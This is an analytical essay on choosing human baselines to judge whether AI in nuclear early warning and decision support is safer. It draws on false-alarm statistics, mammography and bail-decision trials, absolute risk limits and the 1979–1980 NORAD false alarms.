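# Choosing the human baseline when judging whether AI decisions are safer: the evidence of nuclear near misses

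## The question and how nuclear warning works

Calling an AI system "safer than a human" means little until someone specifies the human, the task and the conditions. The human might be a rested specialist with a colleague at the next desk, or one officer at the end of a night shift. The task might be to tell a missile's exhaust plume from sunlight on cloud, or to advise a president whether to fire back. The time available to check might be a quiet week or ten minutes. An AI system could sort sensor data better than the tired officer and still give worse advice than the rested specialist. The human performance that an evaluator compares with the AI system's is the human baseline, and the choice of baseline can by itself determine whether the system is judged safer.

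Nuclear command and control, the arrangements by which governments detect an attack and hold back or release their nuclear weapons, is a good place to study the choice of a human baseline. People and machines have worked on the same warnings since the 1950s, and both have caused and corrected dangerous errors. Because nobody has yet started a nuclear war by mistake, the evidence consists of incidents that ended safely. Each raises the question of what would have happened if a different person or machine had made the decision.

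### The warning chain

A report of attack passes through a warning chain of sensors, operators, conferences and leaders before any order reaches a launch crew. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the American chain. It probably begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and England then track missiles that come over the Arctic, and radars on the American coasts watch for missiles from submarines. Coverage is uneven because the Pentagon has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. American practice requires two independent kinds of sensor to support a warning, so a radar track should match the satellites' heat signature, though a satellite report alone might be enough to wake the president.

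Duty operators handle the next step. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that existing systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, but people interpret the data and judge the threat. If the operators cannot dismiss a warning, it sets off a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. In the early conferences, participants assess the data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, they move to a missile attack conference, where they confirm the details and go through the possible responses. The conferences link the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

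In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his or her identity with codes from a card and chooses among prepared options. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether a president would fire on warning, after the first detonations, or only once the whole attack had landed. If the president gives an order, the Pentagon's command centre sends short encrypted messages to the crews, and two people must independently confirm each message before the crew acts. Nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch.

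All of this has to fit into the flight time of the incoming missile, which by Hays's figures is 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for one from a nearby submarine. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who spent decades studying launch procedures, estimated that warning crews had about three minutes for a first judgement, and that land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after a president's decision. In an intercontinental attack, that leaves about 7 to 22 minutes for the conferences and the president's decision. Missiles that glide and manoeuvre could cut the total flight time to under ten minutes, according to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026). In some scenarios, though, leaders would have days or weeks, as the retired general who first headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center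 points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), so a human baseline taken from one situation does not carry over to the other.

The Soviet warning chain had the same steps as the American one but used different equipment. The physicist Pavel Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) describes how Soviet satellites of the 1980s watched American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a missile's exhaust plume would show against the black of space, and sent their data to a bunker south of Moscow. A duty officer there judged the alarm and passed it up towards the General Staff, the top military command. Radars around the Soviet border could confirm an attack only minutes later, once the missiles had climbed above the horizon. From the mid-1980s the leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General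 Staff each had a briefcase that let them confer and give permission to launch, and the General Staff then sent the orders to the crews. Russia kept this arrangement. The Soviets had about as much time as the Americans, roughly half an hour for a missile from the United States and much less for one from a submarine close by.

The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes it as automatic up to the last step, where a few officers in a bunker had to act. Its designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet leadership rejected it.

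### Four roles for AI

Delegation means giving an AI system a step that a person would otherwise perform. The many steps in the warning chain fall into four roles, and each role needs its own human baseline.

- **Processing sensor data.** The system sorts signals and marks the ones that look like missiles. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software of this kind for the US Space Force, Agahi reports: it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. The human to compare it with is a sensor operator.
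- **Summarising intelligence.** The system condenses reports, intercepts and images into an account of what an adversary is doing. Here the baseline is an analyst, who may have hours.
- **Recommending an action.** The system ranks or drafts options for a commander or a president. It takes over work that planners and senior advisers do now.
- **Deciding.** The system itself orders a launch, or holds one back. The baseline is a head of state.

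Most public alarm is about the deciding role, which governments are also the least likely to hand over to AI. Singer argues that no political leader, elected or not, would give up the most important decision of a lifetime. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. His argument is about motive, so a desperate or badly advised government might still hand over the decision. Even so, it makes the other three roles more pressing to compare.

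Experts disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command systems, partly because they define AI differently. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) had summarised a workshop of 30 specialists who broadly agreed that AI was already there, mainly in early warning and signal processing. The workshop's definition of AI included older software that follows rules written by programmers, and the United States uses such software to combine warning data from several command centres. Someone who reserves the term for systems that learn from data could accept that fact and still agree with Shanahan.

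The same specialists placed early warning among the low-stakes uses and planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier ones. That ranking makes sense if people have time to check the output, but it makes less sense in a warning chain that allows three minutes for a first judgement. Agahi notes that faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms. An error at the sensors affects every later step.

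### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can fail in two ways. It can warn of an attack when there is none (a false alarm), or it can lead to nobody recognising a real attack in time (a missed attack). American doctrine sums up the same two dangers in the "always/never" rule, which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise.

Reducing one error tends to raise the other, and a small invented example shows why. Suppose that software gives every suspicious event a score and sounds the alarm when the score passes a threshold *t*. Harmless events score 0 on average and real launches score 3, and both kinds scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then

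- chance of a false alarm = P(score > *t*, given no attack)
- chance of a missed attack = P(score ≤ *t*, given an attack)

With *t* at 1.5, the chances of a false alarm and a missed attack are both 6.7%. Raising *t* to 2.5 cuts the chance of a false alarm to 0.6% but increases the chance of a missed attack to 31%. As long as some harmless events look more like missiles than some missiles do, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Better discrimination between missiles and harmless events lowers both. For example, if real launches scored 5 on average, a threshold of 2.5 would hold each error at 0.6%.

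Requiring two independent sensors to agree involves the same kind of trade-off. If two of the original sensors, each with a 6.7% chance of each type of error, must both detect an attack before the alarm sounds, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.4%, but the chance of missing an attack nearly doubles, to 13%. The reduction in false alarms also depends on the sensors failing independently, so a common-cause error, a single fault that defeats several checks at once, eliminates it.

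A promise that new software will "reduce false alarms" covers only one of the two kinds of error. A developer could keep that promise by raising the threshold for an alert, which would also make the software more likely to miss a real attack. To compare the software with human operators, an evaluator needs the rates of false alarms and missed attacks for both. Because warning crews have so far dealt with a great many harmless events and no nuclear attacks, their operational record can show how they handle false alarms but not how often they would miss an attack.

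### Near misses, and why both sides quote them

A near miss is an incident that could have led to nuclear use but did not. How close it came is often disputed, because that depends on what people further along the chain would have done. A human or technical fault (the initiating error) starts every near miss, and a human or technical check (the recovery) stops it from going further. In the best-known case, the initiating error was a satellite system's false report of American missiles in 1983, and the recovery was Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov's judgement that the report was wrong.

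Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook whatever the system does not flag, makes people less reliable at catching its errors. Shanahan expects the bias to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence ambiguous. The workshop's specialists pointed to a considerable literature in which people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see good reasons not to. They also worried that operators who rely on machines lose the skill to work without them. If a plan relies on a person to catch the AI system's mistakes, that person may, after years of working with the system, perform worse than the people whose performance set the baseline.

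People cite nuclear near misses both for and against AI because most of the incidents include a failure and a rescue. Critics of AI can point to the rescue and argue that no machine would have matched the person's judgement, while supporters can point to the faulty sensor or careless operator and argue that better software might have caught the problem. They can both be right about the same incident, but neither argument compares an AI system with a person at the same task.

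### What governments have promised

Official policy mostly concerns the deciding role. In a non-binding statement in Lima in November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.

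A month later the American defence authorisation act for 2025 became law. In U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, legislators expressed the view that AI could strengthen "early warning networks" and make planning more efficient. They also declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That wording requires people, not software, to carry out the president's order, but it does not restrict what may inform the decision. Encode, the campaign group that helped to develop the provision, reads it more broadly, as keeping human judgement over nuclear use itself, but agrees in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

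The latest commitment is the least clear. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), do not mention nuclear weapons. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", but this referred to AI in general, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep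 humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024, because a person who presses a button on a machine's advice is involved.

These three commitments rule out AI in only one of the four roles, that of decider. They allow AI to process sensor data, which Congress has encouraged. They also allow it to summarise intelligence and recommend an action, and a president who follows an AI system's recommendation has still, on paper, kept control of the decision. In an earlier paper, written for the United Nations in 2022 and quoted by Shanahan, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That wording is broader, because "informing" would cover the sensors, the summaries and the advice. It would still allow AI in those roles, though,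 and an operator who approves a machine's assessment in a few seconds might satisfy it.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control amounts to when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to do without them. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive, and he wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The specialists at the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance for judging a proposal to add AI to the warning chain, or for comparing it with a change that does not involve AI.

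## What a fair comparison must hold equal

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* urges the Pentagon to write the guidance it lacks for judging AI proposals. Until that guidance exists, evaluators have to decide for themselves which human performance to compare an AI system with and what to hold equal in the comparison. Hospitals and criminal courts have faced both questions with far more data than nuclear forces have, so much of the evidence below comes from breast-cancer screening and bail hearings.

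### Four candidate baselines

An evaluator could choose any of four human baselines:

- The typical operator: the average performance of the people who do the job now, bad nights included.
- The best recorded operator: the strongest performance on file, such as Petrov's in 1983.
- The existing warning chain: everything that stands today between a sensor's signal and a launch order.
- The chain with AI added: the same sequence after an AI system has joined or taken over a step, including any change in how the people around it behave.

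A comparison usually tests the chain with AI added. That chain becomes a baseline when someone proposes removing the people, because AI alone must then do better than people who already have its help.

The operator with the best record is a poor guide to what the next operator will do. If 100 operators each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing on any false alarm, and each faces 20 false alarms, about 36 will finish with a perfect record by luck alone. A single correct call is even weaker evidence, since someone tossing a coin would make it half the time. A record like Petrov's can show only that a person with that information was able to reach the right answer.

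Whether the baseline is one operator or the whole chain matters just as much. In Danish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial AI system on 257,671 past mammograms, with its threshold set so that it wrongly recalled healthy women as often as the first reader did. The AI system alone caught 58.6% of the cancers. The first reader had caught 63.7%, and the full sequence of readers 73.9%.

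Yet when the same system replaced the first reader and the other readers stayed, the sequence caught 74.6% of cancers, statistically no different from before. Using a weaker reader didn't reduce detection because the system caught different cancers, and a check adds most to a sequence when its mistakes differ from those of the other checks. Of the 562 cancers that came to light between screening rounds, the AI system had flagged 109 and the first reader 39.

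The Danish result comes from a simulation, though. It used historical verdicts from second readers who had never seen the AI system's answer. In live use, seeing that answer might influence a second reader's verdict.

### Conditions that have to match

Whichever baseline the evaluator picks, the human and the AI should face the same cases with the same information, time, authority and stakes, and the evaluator should count both kinds of error the same way for each.

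The result of a comparison can reverse if the human and the AI judge different mixes of cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compares two readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. When hospital radiologists first read the images, scattered among thousands from healthy women, they flagged 64% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women. Radiologists who later read the 758 as one batch flagged 84% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. The researchers think the later readers gradually noticed how common cancer was in the batch and unintentionally became more willing to flag images.

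An AI system with a fixed threshold flagged 69% of cancers and cleared 96% of cancer-free cases. It looks better than the routine readers, since it found more cancers with no extra false alarms, but it found far fewer cancers than the readers in the test. Nuclear exercises have the same problem, because a drill in which half the alarms are attacks will not show how the crew behaves when it expects none.

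Information is harder to equalise. In November 1979 a training tape got into an operational American warning computer, which then showed a full Soviet attack. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system built to combine all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the attack for real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Only someone who could check sources other than the sensors could tell the difference. A test that gives the human a telephone but gives the AI system only the sensor feed therefore measures the value of extra information as much as the value of human judgement.

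Whether people and software should get the same information depends on the purpose of the comparison. To compare skill, both sides need identical inputs. To decide whether to install the system, each side should have what it would have in service, so software that would get only a data feed should be tested with only that feed. Extra information does not always help people more than it helps software. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, people who received a few facts about offenders ranked their risk of reoffending about as well as statistical tools did, but the tools ranked it better when more facts were available.

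If an operator would have three minutes to decide, the test should allow three minutes too. Software that answers in a second might leave a person the rest of that time to check its answer, and Lin lists adequate time for review as one mark of a lower-risk use. But people may not use the time to check. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists averaged 21 seconds on each double reading without AI and 13 seconds with it.

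Authority means the power to act on the answer. A duty officer who passes on a warning has not launched anything, so it makes no sense to compare the officer's error rate with that of a system whose output would start a launch. Authority can also be mismatched when the job title stays the same. In a fully automated chain that Lin imagines, the leader still decides, but has only the information the AI system supplied.

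The stakes differ whenever one side knows that the alarm is a drill. The effect on people is hard to predict. Some may take less care, while others may find it easier to dismiss a frightening signal when a mistake would do no harm.

A fair comparison must count both missed cancers and false alarms, because someone who reports only one can truthfully call an AI system "equal to a radiologist" on that measure while hiding that it does worse on the other. In the Danish figures, with a threshold that caught as many cancers as the first reader, the AI system alone recalled 3,369 more women, an increase of 48%. With a threshold that matched the first reader on false alarms, the share of cancers it found was 5.1 percentage points lower.

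Few real comparisons will hold all six points equal, so readers need to know which ones differ. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, requires developers to report the number of people in any human baseline and any important differences between the test those people took and the model's. Developers without a human baseline must explain why and justify the reference point they use instead. These rules aren't specific to chemistry or biology, and a defence ministry could adopt them almost unchanged.

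### Expected harm per alarm

Once both error rates exist, the evaluator needs a way to combine them. The usual method is to weight each error by how often the occasion for it arises and by how much damage it does:

Expected harm per alarm =
P(no attack) × P(passed on, given no attack) × cost of passing on a false alarm
\+ P(attack) × P(dismissed, given an attack) × cost of a missed attack

When an alarm sounds, P(no attack) is the chance that no attack is under way, and P(attack) is the chance that one is. They add up to 1 and do not depend on who or what judges the alarm. The two middle terms are the error rates of the person or system being compared.

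A false alarm should be weighed by the average harm that follows from passing it on. Early in the chain that harm may be small, because later checks will usually stop the warning, but for a president it could be a nuclear war. A missed attack should be weighed only by the harm that recognizing it could have prevented, since the warheads are coming either way. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that missing a first strike may make it more likely to succeed. That would hurt a country that keeps most of its missiles in silos more than one with missiles safe at sea, so the harm from a missed attack depends on the country's forces as well as on its software.

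The harm from the two kinds of error may also fall on different people. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of lending, where the lender loses money on a bad loan but the applicant is harmed by a wrongful refusal. In the nuclear case, a launch caused by a false alarm would kill people in another country, who have no say in where the threshold is set.

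Some invented numbers show how much the first terms matter. Let an operator wrongly pass on 5% of false alarms and dismiss 1% of real attacks, and let an AI system pass on 1% and dismiss 4%. The AI system then does less expected harm whenever

0.04 × P(no attack) × cost of passing on a false alarm > 0.03 × P(attack) × cost of a missed attack

In quiet times, perhaps one alarm in 100,000 is real, and the AI system does better unless missing an attack is more than about 133,000 times as bad as passing on a false alarm. In a grave crisis, perhaps one in ten is real, and the same operator does better than the same software if missing an attack is more than 12 times as bad. *Out of the Loop Again* treats a lower rate of both errors as a possible benefit of AI. A system that achieved this would do better than the operator however likely an alarm was to be real and however bad each error was.

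The formula measures harm per alarm. A system that does less harm per alarm can still do more harm per year if it raises ten times as many alarms. The formula also leaves out any attack that never sets off an alarm.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an operator passes on 5% of false alarms and an AI system passes on 1%. Two later checks each pass on 10% of the false alarms that reach them.

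| Arrangement | False alarms that get through |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 5% |
| AI system alone | 1% |
| Operator, then two independent checks | 5% × 10% × 10% = 0.05% |
| AI system, then two independent checks | 1% × 10% × 10% = 0.01% |
| AI system, then two checkers who defer to it | 1% × 50% × 50% = 0.25% |

The AI system alone is five times better than the operator and 20 times worse than the existing chain, so advocates on either side could cite a true comparison that supports them. If the AI system replaces the operator and the later checks work as before, the chain becomes five times safer. But if the later checkers come to trust the AI system and each let half of its mistakes through, the chain becomes five times more dangerous than it was with the operator, even though the AI system still makes only a fifth of the operator's errors. The two chains are equally safe when each checker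 passes about 22% of the AI system's mistakes, so doubling the checkers' old pass rate would leave some of the benefit, while tripling it would make the chain more dangerous than before.

Deference on that scale would be automation bias, and the mammogram readers show one way it can appear. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave their radiologists the AI system's verdicts, the readers missed 39 cancers they had caught without them and caught 16 they had missed. They also sent many fewer healthy women for further tests, so the advice moved them towards the AI system's own balance of errors instead of simply making them worse. When people see the AI's answer might matter too. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged more accurately if they committed to a judgement before seeing a wrong AI answer.

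The existing chain's 0.05% may also be too low, because it assumes that the two human checks fail independently. If both checkers read the same faulty display and always err together, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and 0.5% of false alarms get through. The AI system alone would then let through only twice as many false alarms as the chain. An evaluator who tests the AI for common-cause errors but assumes that the people err independently biases the comparison in the people's favour.

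The table also leaves out missed attacks. Each added step that can stop a warning makes them more likely, as does requiring two sensors to agree. If each step dismisses 2% of the real attacks that reach it, the operator and two checkers together miss 5.9%, and adding an AI system as a fourth step raises this to 7.8%.

An AI system can also be set up so that it can add warnings but not dismiss them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI system's result, and any mammogram above a set AI score went to a joint discussion even if both had cleared it. The study found this triple reading superior to the conventional kind. This arrangement protects the readers' independence at the first stage, but in a warning chain it would send more false alarms to the people higher up.

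### Outcomes that nobody observes

All of these calculations need error rates, and records of past decisions may not supply them. Bail decisions are the clearest example, because a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied this gap, in which the human decisions being evaluated also determine which outcomes (or "labels") enter the data. An algorithm might have released some of the defendants the judge jailed, and nobody can tell from the records whether it would have been right.

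Their method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, so the outcomes of those 90 are known. The researcher has the algorithm jail the ten of them it ranks as riskiest, then compares the conduct of the remaining 80 with that of 80 people whom a stricter judge released from a similar hundred. The method needs judges who see comparable cases, and it can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the most lenient judge. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their colleagues used similar reasoning in 2018 to argue that an algorithm could improve on judges' bail decisions.

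Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) got a less favourable result from an experiment in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly assigned whether the judge saw a computer-generated risk score and its recommendation to release the defendant on a signature or demand cash. Random assignment solves part of the missing-outcome problem, because the two groups of defendants should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released, even though that share is unknown. If judges who see the score release more of these people, they must demand cash from correspondingly fewer. The unknown share cancels out, so researchers can calculate the difference in errors between the two groups without knowing either group's error rate.

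The score made no significant difference to how often judges were wrong. Some outcomes were still missing for the score acting alone, because judges had demanded cash from some defendants who would have been released under the score. These cases made up 9.4% of the hearings at which the judge had no score, so the researchers calculated the range of possible results. The score alone did worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, and using it tended to result in cash demands for more people who would have caused no trouble. It was a fixed formula using age and criminal history, so the result does not show how current AI would perform. A large language model that the researchers tried in the judge's place also did worse, but that test was in 2024.

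The evidence from nuclear warning has a different gap. Whatever the operator does, the truth about an alarm comes out within an hour or so, because the warheads either land or do not. We know that Petrov's alarm was false, but we cannot observe whether his superiors would have stopped the warning if he had passed it on.

D'Amour points out that an evaluator can rerun an AI system on old cases but cannot rerun a person's live decision. A developer who had the satellite data from 1983 could test new software on them. A right answer would still prove little if the developer had built or trained the software with that incident in mind, since Petrov had no advance knowledge of it.

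### A trial against existing practice

Screening programmes can learn many of their missing outcomes by waiting, because a cancer that the readers overlooked often shows itself later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) did this in Sweden in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram, sent the higher-risk ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them.

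The comparison was between an existing chain and the same chain with AI added. The chain with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Random assignment made the cases comparable, the stakes were real for everyone, and the researchers counted both kinds of error. This is a very fair comparison, but it does not show that AI reads mammograms better than a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every image.

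The main question was whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The researchers decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher than under standard reading (the non-inferiority margin). They counted 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a rate 12% lower. Allowing for chance, the true rate with AI support could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, which is just inside the margin.

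A health service can reasonably accept that uncertainty in return for more cancers found and less work. A government would probably not accept new warning software that could be up to 18% more likely to miss an attack. It also couldn't calculate such a limit, because the Swedish result rests on 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women, and there are no real attacks from which to count a warning system's misses.

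### An absolute limit instead

Every comparison so far is relative, so a poor baseline makes the test easy to pass. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that evaluators often measure AI systems against human or automated systems that nobody has formally certified. Showing that a new system is "no worse than baseline" then does not show that the baseline was acceptable.

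The alternative is to limit the risk itself and let operators choose how to stay within the limit. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that nuclear-armed states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch under 1 in 10,000,000 per year. They base this on the regulation of civil reactors, for which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had by 1986 set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

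Saltini and Pan would use event trees to check a command system against the limit. An analyst starts from an initiating error, such as an AI system inventing threat data, and gives each safeguard, such as the automatic correction or the operator who goes back to the source data, a probability of failing. Multiplying the probabilities along the branch where every safeguard fails gives the risk from that error, and adding the risks from all such branches gives the total. The worked example above was a small event tree.

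That example also shows how far apart the relative and absolute standards can be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chain faces ten serious false alarms a year and that every one that gets through causes a launch. The existing chain, which lets through 0.05% of them, would produce an accidental launch about once in 200 years. With the AI system in the operator's place and the checks still independent, that would fall to once in 1,000 years. The new chain easily passes the relative test, but it exceeds the absolute limit by a factor of 10,000, and the existing chain exceeds it by even more. A comparison with the human baseline alone would not show that either chain exceeds the limit.

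An absolute limit on the accident rate also removes the need to choose which operator to compare with, and it applies to a chain without AI as well. Saltini and Pan argue that a promise to keep humans in the loop gives no assurance that accidents will stay below any particular rate.

The main drawback of an absolute threshold is that very low error rates are extremely hard to prove. Saltini and Pan concede that event trees deal poorly with human and organisational failings, which is why reactor regulators still insist on layers of backup. Saltini and Pan also accept that states might find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or might decide that even 1 in 10,000,000 is too high. A relative test requires less information. The Dane County researchers could measure the difference between two sets of decisions without knowing the error rate of either.

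The limit that Saltini and Pan propose also covers only accidental launches. A command system that blocked every order would meet this limit but be useless as a deterrent, so missed attacks and blocked orders need a separate limit.

Someone also has to choose the safety threshold, and engineering alone cannot do that. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who treated "how safe is safe enough" as a question partly of science and partly of public policy. The paper warns that talk of an AI arms race is already pushing safety thresholds down. Saltini and Pan see a similar pressure on states that believe they are at a strategic disadvantage, which may accept more risk in return for speed. A human baseline offers some protection against this pressure, because the level of safety operators already achieve is harder to argue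 down than a figure in a draft treaty.

A government can use both standards. Saltini and Pan pair their numerical limit with a relative goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. The government would use the relative test to decide whether to make the change, and the absolute one to decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

Both depend on figures that governments do not release. American forces regularly test whether launch orders would get through, but the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* reports that the quantitative results remain classified and that the overall probability of success is unknown. Researchers outside government have to rely mostly on incidents that have become public.

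## What went wrong in eight near misses, and what stopped it

Eight incidents between 1960 and 2018 show that an analyst may classify a near miss as a machine error, a human error or a human success, depending on which step they count.

An initiating error counts as human if someone misread, mishandled or failed to pass on something while the equipment worked as designed. It counts as technical if equipment or software failed, or if a situation arose that the designers had overlooked, and as mixed if the incident required both human and technical errors. A recovery counts as technical only if a device stopped the incident unaided. It counts as human if people stopped the incident by using their judgement or asking one another, and as mixed if they relied on sensor readings that contradicted the alarm.

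### Alarms that sensor data corrected

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American-Canadian warning headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, saw the same picture. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a secret report, which Odom, a White House military aide, prepared for delivery (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*).

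By Brown's account, a simulated attack got into the live warning display, and NORAD's staff could not tell at first that it was simulated. They started the alerting procedure, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there had noticed that it did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The conference declared the alarm false in less than six minutes.

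Accounts differ on what the forces did in those minutes. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post without him on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites a New York Times report that missile bases went on "low level alert", and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown wrote within two weeks and had access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

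The cause is less certain than most retellings suggest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the familiar version, in which a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. It says NORAD was testing its new computers with attack-simulation software, and the simulation appeared on the live display for reasons nobody could explain. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Carter's deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, called Brown's explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball", according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*.

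Managers also played a part. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. After the alarm, the Air Force built a test centre away from the mountain for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). An analyst could therefore blame the technician, the software or the budget, and the official investigation does not settle which was at fault.

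The failure of June 1980, caused by a faulty 46-cent chip, is easier to trace. To check that the lines were open, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, explains that the chip, which was in the equipment that assembled these messages, began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

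At 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, to reduce the risk of losing the bombers on the ground. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after SAC's first false warning, the Pentagon's screens also began to show an attack, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter. The screens soon listed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

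Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts judged the data false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's screen had stayed clear throughout because its data arrived by a different route. This helped its officers dismiss the alarm, but it also prevented them from seeing what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

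The response continued after the people in charge had stopped believing the warning. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. Calling the conference automatically started the process of launching the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The president's airborne command post taxied into position at Andrews Air Force Base, according to a White House fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser circulated (Brzezinski, 1980). The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

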